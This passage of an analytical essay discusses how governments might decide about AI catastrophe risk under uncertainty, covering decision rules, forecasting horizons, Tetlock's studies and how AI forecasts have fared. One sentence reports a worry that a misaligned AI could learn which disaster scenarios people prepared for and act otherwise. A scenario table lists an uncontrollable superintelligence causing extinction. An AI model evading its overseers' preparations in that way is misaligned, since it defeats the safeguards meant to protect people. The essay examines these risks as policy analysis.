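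Suppose serious estimates of the risk range from 0.3% to 10%. They are all above the first government's break-even point of 0.1%, so it should buy the safeguard even if its advisers still disagree about the risk. The second government's break-even point of 2% is inside the range, so it needs either more evidence or a rule for deciding without it.

Ellsberg's rule would give the second government an answer. If its best estimate is 1% and the highest risk it considers possible is 10%, delay has the lower expected loss unless the government puts more than 8/9 of the weight on its best estimate. At a weight of 8/9, the weighted average of 1% and 10% is 2%, the ordinary break-even point, so here the rule amounts to acting on a single probability somewhat above the best estimate. For the urn, however, no single set of probabilities fits the rule's answers, because the worst mix for bet 2 has no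 black balls and the worst mix for bet 3 has no yellow ones.

The example so far leaves out the benefits people lose while they wait, such as new medicines. If these are worth 5 units, the total loss from delay is 6 units.

| Policy | Loss if no catastrophe | Loss if catastrophe | Worth it if the risk is above | Decision if the risk is 0.3% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard without delay | 0.05 | 50.05 | 0.1% | buy it |
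| Safeguard with delay | 1 | 51 | 2% | not settled |
| The same, counting lost benefits | 6 | 56 | 12% | do nothing |

The worst-case rule still favours delay, because the largest loss is 56 with delay and 100 without it. The regret rule does too, because the largest regret is 6 with delay and 44 without it. Critics object that such rules can ignore large benefits, and the objection holds in this case.

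A cautious government could plan for the highest probability in its range instead of the worst outcome. At 10%, doing nothing has an expected loss of 10 and delay has one of 11, so the government would not delay. If delay involved no lost benefits, its expected loss would be 6, and the government would delay. This seems a much better way to be cautious, although it makes the decision depend heavily on the top of the range.

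The worst-case rule also depends on which disasters people think of. Suppose delaying AI means a vaccine comes too late to stop a pandemic, and the loss is 110 units. The worst case for delay is then worse than the worst case for doing nothing, so the rule leads to the opposite choice.

The benefits lost through delay can be as hard to estimate as the risk of catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues note that badly designed rules may favour large companies over start-ups and discourage research, and nobody can count the innovations never pursued. If the lost benefits could range from 0 to 5 units, the break-even risk could range from 2% to 12%.

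### Ranges that are too wide or get wider

A range gives both sides of a decision an excuse only when the break-even point falls inside it. Someone who wants a delay can point to the 10% end of the range, and someone who opposes it can point to 0.3%, but nobody who accepts that range and the other figures in the example can reject the cheap safeguard on grounds of expected cost. The worry that a wide range can justify anything therefore applies only to some decisions. Sarma and colleagues make a similar complaint about the argument that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much, which people can use to defend almost any spending on precautions.

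Explaining where the ends of the range come from is harder. Someone who refuses to say "3%" because it is too precise has now given two precise numbers, and these can change the decision. If the bottom of the range were 2.1%, a delay that gives up 1 unit would be worthwhile across the whole range. The best reply is probably that people don't need to defend the exact ends, only the claim that the risk is above, or below, the break-even point for the decision they face.

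A range from 0% to 100% has a different problem, because no evidence can narrow it. Someone who starts at 0% or 100% stays there however strong the evidence is. Estimates in between move, but together they still cover the whole range. Philosophers call this belief inertia, and avoiding it requires a starting range that excludes some probabilities.

New evidence can widen even a narrow range, an effect called dilation. The philosopher Roger White gives an example with a fair coin. Someone takes a claim you know nothing about and writes whichever is true, the claim or its denial, on the heads side and the other on the tails side. They cover the heads and tails markings and toss the coin, and it lands with the claim facing up. Before the toss, your probability for heads was exactly 50%. Now the coin shows heads only if the claim is true, so your range for heads is the same as your range for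 the claim, 0% to 100%. The same would happen if the denial landed facing up.

A safety test could have a similar effect if nobody knows whether it detects dangerous AI systems or they are especially good at passing it. Defenders reply that each committee member has updated correctly, and that the evidence has exposed a disagreement about what the result means. That seems right, but for someone with a single probability, free information never makes a decision worse on average, and dilation partly undermines that guarantee.

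A wider range can still be more useful. Suppose new evidence is ten times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. The range of 0.3% to 10% becomes about 3% to 53%, which is much wider but entirely above 2%. The government that couldn't decide about a delay costing 1 unit can therefore go ahead with it.

The philosopher Adam Elga raised another problem. In an AI version of it, one programme gains 15 units if AI proves dangerous and loses 10 if it proves safe, and a second gains 15 if AI proves safe and loses 10 if it proves dangerous. If the probability of danger could be anything from 0% to 100%, each programme's expected value could be anything from −10 to 15, so a government might reject both. Yet the two together gain 5 units whatever happens. Elga argued that no decision rule for ranges could prevent this mistake, but later acknowledged that one does. A government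 can avoid it here by assessing the programmes together.

### When nobody can list the outcomes

All these calculations assume that people know what might happen. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King use the term "radical uncertainty" for situations in which people can't think of all the relevant outcomes. Carpenter and colleagues argue that AI is such a case, and that probabilities lose much of their meaning when the list of outcomes is incomplete. The second claim may go too far, since a forecaster can give a probability to "a catastrophe nobody has described". But nobody can estimate the damage from such a catastrophe in detail or design a defence against it.

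Harford suggests that the mainframe manufacturer should have hired a science-fiction writer instead of forecasting demand. Scenario planning is a more organised version of this. Planners describe several possible futures, including ones that seem unlikely, and ask what they would do in each. Sarma and colleagues compare it with how military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without everyone first agreeing on how likely one is.

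*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes a workshop that a Canadian research centre and the Canadian government held in March 2025 for about 30 officials, researchers and people from the AI industry. The organisers began with three uncertainties: how fast AI would improve, how well people could control it, and how many developers would be at the frontier. For the first, they described five paths to 2030, from no further progress to AI more capable than all of humanity. Combining those paths with just two levels of control and three possibilities for the number of developers would give 30 combinations. The organisers chose five scenarios that showed neglected dangers and matched each with possible responses.

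| Scenario for 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| AI stalls near its current level and becomes easier to control | misuse | promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| AI is advanced but short of AGI, and mostly controllable | people gradually lose their role in decisions | manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Two or more actors have a controllable superintelligence | war | cooperate internationally to prevent conflict |
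| One actor has a controllable superintelligence | global tyranny | cooperate to make sure that it serves humanity |
| Nobody can control a superintelligence | human extinction or loss of power | cooperate to prevent anyone from building it |

International cooperation appears in most of the rows, so a government could start on it without deciding which scenario is most likely. Sarma and colleagues recommend building up technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems, which would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. They would make other policies depend on events, with security rules tied to what AI systems can do, even before their release, and help for workers tied to actual job losses. Governments would still need to set up the programmes for workers beforehand.

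Scenarios are less helpful when the responses conflict or compete for money. Promoting AI adoption may speed up the development that the response in the last row is meant to prevent, and choosing between the two requires judging how likely each scenario is. Cass-Beggs and da Mota make such judgements when they call a stall unlikely and cite the pace of progress as a reason to prepare for AGI within five years.

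### Adding probabilities to stories

Carpenter and colleagues' "dark speculation" puts probabilities on disaster scenarios. They base it on a US terrorism insurance programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary attacks. In one attack, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta on a Tuesday morning. The scenario gives details such as the size of the bomb and the direction of the wind, so each insurer can check which of its customers would be affected.

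For AI, an agency would write a similarly detailed story of a catastrophe. Insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely it is over a given period and how much damage it would do. They would also keep updating their estimates for events that have happened. The agency would multiply each event's expected frequency by its average loss, add up the results, and publish the total with the story. It would then repeat the process with another story. A catastrophe with an expected frequency of 0.5% a year and a loss of 40 units, and another with 2% and 3 units, would together add 0.26 units a year to the total.

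Carpenter and colleagues want one group to write the stories and a separate group, the underwriters, to estimate the probabilities, so that even a frightening story can get a very low probability. They also want the stories to identify points at which someone could have prevented the disaster, which would make the stories useful even if the estimates are poor. They warn against a version of the worst-case rule in which imagining the end of the world is enough to justify the strictest possible regulation.

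The detail that helps underwriters estimate losses makes the probabilities harder to estimate. The chance of a bomb on that corner at 11 o'clock that morning is practically zero, so the underwriters have to decide which similar attacks the story represents, and their answer could vary enormously. They also can't check their estimates against events that never happen. Carpenter and colleagues add a problem that insurers of buildings don't face: a misaligned AI might learn which scenarios people have prepared for and do something else. They suggest keeping some of the stories secret, though this would make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in them.

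## Whether a shorter horizon makes forecasts more accurate

Anyone who puts a probability on an AI catastrophe has to choose a period for it. Until recently, many people chose the period to 2100. A forecast to the end of 2031 is probably more reliable in some ways.

Today's evidence is more relevant to a five-year forecast than to a much longer one. The AI systems of 2028 will probably come from existing companies and use methods similar to current ones, whereas nobody can examine the systems of 2090. A shorter horizon also leaves less time for something unexpected to intervene. Suppose each year brings a 5% chance that an unforeseen war, law or discovery makes the forecast useless. The forecast then has a 77% chance of remaining useful until the end of 2031, but only a 2% chance of remaining useful until the end of 2100. Forecasters also find out sooner whether they were right, so those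 who are wrong about 2031 can change their methods for 2040, unless they failed to predict a catastrophe that killed everyone.

An AI catastrophe would still be unprecedented. Five years may also be a longer horizon than it looks, because people who expect transformative AI by 2031 expect past trends to stop holding. If automated research speeds up progress as much as Patel expects, the next five years could contain 25 years' worth of change, and the accuracy of past 25-year forecasts could be a better guide than that of five-year ones.

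### What Tetlock's earlier projects measured

Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment project collected forecasts from 1987 to 2003. A typical question was whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years. People often cite the project as proof that experts are useless beyond five years, and Tetlock encouraged this reading by writing in 2015 that the experts' accuracy had "declined toward chance five years out".

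The decline was small. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), a review for the funder Open Philanthropy, gives the scores in a note. The table converts them into more familiar units, using Tetlock's explanation of what they mean. Short-term forecasts look one or two years ahead, and long-term forecasts usually look three to five.

| Forecasts | Typical gap between stated probability and frequency | Variation in outcomes predicted |
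|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts, long-term | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-experts, short-term | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts, long-term | 14 points | 13% |

A forecaster who couldn't tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones would score 0% in the last column. Experts weren't very good at forecasting over either horizon, but they were only slightly worse over the longer one.

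The project also produced almost no evidence about longer horizons. When Tetlock published the results in 2005, only a few ten-year forecasts had come due, and no 25-year ones. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues discuss whether forecasting beyond three or five years is futile, and write that the project "presented no data bearing directly on that controversy". The project did show that experts struggled to beat well-educated people from other fields and often had trouble beating a simple extrapolation.

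Tetlock's next study, the Good Judgment Project, provides even less evidence about five-year forecasts, because most of its questions were about events between a month and a year away. The project competed in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Kokotajlo (2019) reports in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. According to Open Philanthropy's review, about 375 days before a yes-or-no question closed, ordinary forecasters were roughly no better than chance at picking the right answer. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125.

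So on these questions, forecasters' skill mattered more than forecasting 200 days closer to the outcome. But the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer was between 10% and 90%, and most people's five-year forecasts of an AI catastrophe fall outside that range.

Forecasts improve close to a deadline partly because forecasters already know what happened in much of the period. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. By December, forecasters knew what had happened in the first eleven months. Moving the deadline for an AI catastrophe from 2100 to 2031 doesn't give forecasters this advantage, because all five years are still in the future.

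Muehlhauser hoped to learn from old technology forecasts how accurate forecasts are over ten years or more. He found that many were too vague to score. A 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, for example, set no standard of reliability. Few forecasters gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple forecasting method to compare their results with, so a high success rate might only mean that the questions were easy.

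Precise forecasts could also be hard to score. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. A study that Muehlhauser commissioned treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, so it marked this one as wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

The accuracy of a forecast seems to depend less on how far ahead it is made than on whether the process being forecast stays the same. Lunsford and West (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, found that simple statistical models were reasonably well calibrated 10 and 25 years ahead. These models extend past patterns, so they would probably do badly even at five years if transformative AI arrived and changed those patterns.

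### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

The 2024 paper reports how some of Tetlock's longer forecasts turned out. He had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and back the claim with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether borders would change, through secession or a shift in the boundary between two states. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022.

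Four of the 1988 group and 11 of the 1997 group counted as experts on nuclear proliferation, and nine of the 1997 group counted as experts on borders. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. It also shows how two simple rules would have scored: giving every country a 0% chance of change, and giving every country the actual rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

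| Question | How often change happened | Always give 0% | Always give the frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
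| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Brier scores (lower is better) got worse as the horizon lengthened, about 2.5 times faster for borders than for nuclear weapons. This is partly because change is rarer over five years than over longer periods, and it is easy to score well on something that almost never happens. A fairer test is to compare the forecasters with a rule that always forecasts the true frequency. The nuclear experts' score was about a third of the rule's at ten years and half at 25, so they still had considerable skill. On borders, both groups' scores were about two thirds of the rule's at five and ten years, and nearly 90% at 25.

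The five-year nuclear questions are the most like a forecast of AI catastrophe, because the event was so rare, but the experts' scores also look least impressive on them. The answer was yes to only one of the 42 questions (Pakistan, which tested weapons in 1998), so someone who said 0% to everything would have scored about as well as the experts. The experts gave Pakistan a 58% chance on average, compared with 3% for countries that didn't change. That looks like real insight, but it's hard to conclude much from one event.

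Over all three periods, the nuclear experts were better than non-experts at spotting danger without raising false alarms. When they gave an event a chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. The experts knew which countries to watch because all three already had the means to acquire nuclear weapons or a programme to do so.

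Expertise didn't help at all in forecasting border changes. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this may be because the engineering needed for a bomb is much better understood than the politics of secession. An AI catastrophe would involve both engineering and politics. Experts may well be able to forecast which abilities AI systems will have in two years, but forecasting how companies and governments will respond seems closer to forecasting border changes.

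Tetlock and colleagues admit that the study has serious weaknesses. The samples were small, the measure of expertise was crude, and forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The researchers also chose slow-moving topics to give long-range forecasting a chance, and the period turned out to be fairly quiet. They warn against drawing sweeping conclusions.

For AI forecasting, the study's worst problem may be its answer scale. Forecasters could choose only multiples of 10% and were instructed to round down if a chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. A forecaster who thought the risk was 4% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was one in a million. So we can't learn from the study whether people can distinguish small risks five years ahead, which most forecasts of AI catastrophe require.

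### How a yearly risk adds up

Moving a deadline closer should also change the forecast itself. If an event has a chance $f$ of happening in each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in $T$ years is

$$1 - (1 - f)^T$$

A risk of 1% a year comes to 4.9% over five years, 22% over 25 years and 63% over a century. (Adding up the years would give 5%, 25% and 100%.) A 10% risk by the end of 2100, spread evenly over 74 years, comes to about 0.7% by the end of 2031.

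People often get this wrong. In 1997 Tetlock also asked about the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The table compares the average answers with what the formula gives if the ten-year answer is right and the risk stays constant.

| Period | Nuclear experts said | Formula gives | Non-experts said | Formula gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
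| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The experts' averages fit the formula well at 25 and 100 years. The non-experts' averages rise much too slowly, although part of the gap comes from averaging people who disagree. On the nuclear and border questions too, most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more raised it too little for the longer periods. So scaling down a forecast for 2100 could give a forecast for 2031 that is far too high or too low, depending on which of the two the forecaster thought about properly.

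The experts also scored better on nuclear war, but only because none occurred. If one had broken out by 2007, their Brier score would have been 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the non-experts.

A constant risk is a poor model of AI anyway, if AI systems become more dangerous as they become more capable. Suppose instead that the yearly risk climbs through 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10% between 2027 and 2031. These numbers are invented, but the shape is roughly what someone who expects rapid progress might have in mind. The five-year risk is then

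$$1 - 0.999 \times 0.997 \times 0.99 \times 0.97 \times 0.90 \approx 0.139$$

or about 14%. Nearly 10 points of this come from 2031 alone, so the total depends heavily on when the climb happens.

| Climb | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | Five-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year earlier | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| As above | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 14% |
| A year later | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 4% |

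Getting the timing wrong by one year changes the five-year answer by a factor of about three. The same mistake would hardly matter in a forecast to 2100, because the whole climb would happen before then either way. In this respect a short horizon makes forecasting harder, since the forecaster has to be right about the timing as well as the danger.

A climbing risk also makes it harder to learn from the early years. In the middle row, the chance of getting from 2027 to the end of 2030 without a catastrophe is 96%. A constant risk of 3% a year gives the same five-year total of 14%, but an 89% chance of getting through those four years. Four years without a catastrophe would be only 1.08 times as likely if the risk were climbing as if it were constant, so they would barely help anyone tell whether the risk for 2031 was 10% or 3%.

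### What would settle the point

In a good test, the same people would forecast the same topics over several time horizons and could give very small probabilities. The topics would include technologies whose progress suddenly sped up. Tetlock and colleagues propose that sceptics and defenders of long-range forecasting design such studies together and commit in advance to what would change their minds.

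As an example, they imagine a bet on how much expertise helps beyond five years, measured by the gap between experts' and non-experts' scores. For the nuclear questions, that gap was 0.4 standard deviations. Sceptics might predict a gap of 0 and defenders a gap of 0.2, each with a normal distribution, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.15 respectively. Finding 0.4 again in a new study would then be about 800 times as likely on the defenders' view, while finding 0 would be only about 3.6 times as likely on the sceptics' view. Sceptics are taking the bigger gamble because their prediction is more precise.

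A new study of five-year forecasts takes five years, and existing tests of AI forecasters are not a substitute. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions resolved so far on ForecastBench, a leading test, are mostly the ones with the shortest horizons. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone who is well calibrated on whether an AI system will pass a particular benchmark next year may be badly calibrated on when AI will reach human-level general intelligence.

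Language models trained only on old text might offer a quicker test, because the events they would forecast have already happened. *Vintage Large Language Models* suggests testing forecasting methods on a model trained on text up to 2019. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) found that descriptions of events after 1913 were harder for such models to predict, while a modern model showed little change over time. The team behind Talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931, found that events after the cutoff were harder for it to predict, with the difficulty rising especially for the 1950s and 1960s and then levelling off. The team plans to measure how forecasting "decays at longer horizons", according to Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*.

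To turn surprise at past events into a measure of forecasting, researchers would also need to include plausible events that didn't happen, ask for probabilities, and make sure that no later text had leaked into the training data. They could then test whether a model trained only on text up to 1913 predicts 1918 better than 1938, and whether that is still true for inventions that broke a trend. There may be too few of those inventions for a precise answer, but the results would be more direct evidence about AI than forecasts of borders, and researchers wouldn't have to wait until 2032 to get them.

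## How well forecasters have predicted AI so far

Some predictions about AI can now be checked. Panels of experts and superforecasters have mostly underestimated progress, while people excited or alarmed about AI have often expected too much too soon. Nearly all of these predictions are about what AI systems can do or how widely people use them, and very few are about harm.

### The tournament of 2022

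From June to October 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had four stages and 172 questions covering AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. This is the tournament in which Narayanan and Kapoor found estimates that differed by a factor of more than 100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers wanted participants to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

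By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. Four were about AI's scores on the benchmarks MATH (mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (reading), and its performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

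| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes weren't independent, because language models improved much faster than people expected and that raised all four results together. Forecasting them wrongly was therefore closer to one big miss than to four, and even a well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes miss like this. If the outcomes had been independent, the experts' figures would have made the whole set about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' figures did.

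The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies, so they did not simply doubt all new technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The participants also expected machines to remove 32 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. Perhaps people underestimate how fast software improves and overestimate how fast anyone can build industrial plants, but this is a small sample.

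Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities, or about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

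A forecaster of AI benchmark results should probably start by extending the trend and depart from it only for a good reason, but someone forecasting an AI catastrophe has no such trend to extend.

### Milestones that came early

In 2025, experts on the LEAP panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance of this happening by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. For 2030, the median was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

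In 2026, AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof by an internal AI system that the equations for a moving fluid can break down. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's AI model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of code. On 21 November, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had verified every step.

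LEAP's question is technically still open, because it counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does. The institute waits at least two years after a proof is published, and until mathematicians generally accept it. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, noticed this rule and gave only a 2% chance for 2027 and 40% for 2030. If a journal publishes either proof in 2027, the institute could recognise it in 2029, but it took seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved earlier.

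The panel's 20% was therefore partly a forecast of how quickly the Clay Institute would act. Someone who gave the institute a 50% chance of recognising a solution in time would arrive at 20% by giving AI a 40% chance of finding one by about 2028. Their error about AI would then be much smaller than the 20% suggests.

This excuse doesn't apply to a later forecast. After the Navier–Stokes proof, LEAP's superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. (They presumably had a looser test in mind, since the two-year rule would have made this impossible.) The Riemann proof came almost six weeks before that deadline. Williams adds that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

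OpenAI started its AI system on all six unsolved Millennium problems a week before announcing the Navier–Stokes proof. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, got the timing about right. He said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, which pointed to the middle of 2026, though a rival company solved one first. After considering whether the remark was hype, Mayland gave it more weight than anything else in his forecast. He suspected that other panellists had never seen it.

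LEAP's forecast of how long a task AI can complete also looks too low. The evaluation group METR measures tasks by how long they take a human expert, and reports the length at which an AI system succeeds 80% of the time. In spring 2026 the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes. More than 80% of the rise that experts expected over eight months had happened within three weeks. The record can't go down, but new models raise it in jumps, so the pace of those three weeks is a poor guide to the rest of the year.

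The largest miss by a panel of specialists was in biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters. Asked when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, most participants said after 2030. In April 2025, a few months after they answered, the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched that team.

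### Milestones that came late

Public predictions by well-known people have a worse record in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of them, and by 4 September five had settled. The one that came true was an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, the same event to which superforecasters had given 2.3%. The other four failed:

- Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
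- Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code in 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The site picks the loudest predictions, which tend to be extreme, so one success in five is not a fair estimate of how often such people are right. The annual State of AI Report provides a less selective record. It makes about ten predictions for the coming year and grades them in the next edition. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 (48%) came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. It is hard to know whether this is good because the predictions came without probabilities. The forecasters would be very well calibrated if they had thought each prediction about 50% likely, but terribly calibrated if they had been sure of them all.

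The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, contains predictions specific enough to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project estimates that the quantities it had predicted moved at about 65% of the expected pace during 2025. For example, it expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year, but the best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue (its current revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

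The 65% figure depends on how they averaged. They took an average for each category of prediction, such as computing power, and then combined the categories. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. They also graded their own predictions, before the mathematical results of autumn 2026.

In the original scenario, AI went from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, the transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. A revised estimate that also allows for slower growth in computing power and staff puts it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The delay matters a lot for a forecast for the end of 2027 but much less for one for the end of 2031, because the whole transition still falls before then.

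Some verdicts depend on who does the grading. The AI Futures Project called its own prediction that AI systems in 2025 would work more like employees fairly accurate, while AI Forecast Ledger counted Altman's similar prediction as a miss. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded the main predictions of a 2024 essay that expected AGI by 2027. It rated three as on track, four as still open or too early to grade, and one, that open-source AI would fade away, as clearly wrong.

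The best evidence on whether worried forecasters exaggerate may come from a survey by the AI Digest, a newsletter and website, which asked 421 people to forecast AI progress by the end of 2025. Most of them had some experience in AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

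| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
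| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters sometimes expected too much and sometimes too little. They were about right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but someone who began from the correct $6.4 billion and expected it to triple would still have guessed too low, at $19.2 billion. But they expected the public to worry about technology much more than it did.

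The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models' abilities were. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping with biological, chemical and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters. As in the virology survey, they were most wrong about biology. According to Epoch AI, many of them doubted that models could help people with only basic training.

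People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well in the survey as people who expected them later. This makes sense because people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about how much they matter. Ege Erdil, for instance, has argued for long timelines without expecting slow benchmark progress.

Adoption of AI often lags behind its capabilities. Mayland notes that a company with a good self-driving car still has to deal with regulations city by city. He expects driverless cars to provide 2.2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert on the panel expects 7.3%. Revenue is a partial counterexample, because it grew faster than even people with short timelines expected.

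Forecasts can look accurate on average when some milestones arrive earlier than predicted and others later. A 2016 survey asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concluded that their answers had been "just right" overall. AI had started writing high-school essays but still couldn't fold laundry or play Angry Birds well. The blog Planned Obsolescence, however, found that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. Both can be true, but for someone worried about AI-designed viruses or automated AI research, overestimating progress on laundry does little to make up for underestimating progress in language models.

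### From capabilities to catastrophe

The biology survey gives the clearest reason to think that people who underestimate AI's progress also underestimate its dangers. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%. If AI matched the best virologists on the troubleshooting test by early 2026, the median rose to 1.5%. Suppose one person gave both answers. Let $c$ be the chance they gave to AI passing the test by then, and $r$ the risk they saw if it did not. Then

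$$0.3\% = c \times 1.5\% + (1 - c)\,r$$

Since $r$ can't be negative, $c$ can be at most 20%. The low estimate of the danger therefore depended on the belief that AI probably wouldn't pass the test so soon. AI did pass it, so by their own reasoning this person should now say 1.5%. (Medians from a group needn't fit together as neatly as one person's answers.)

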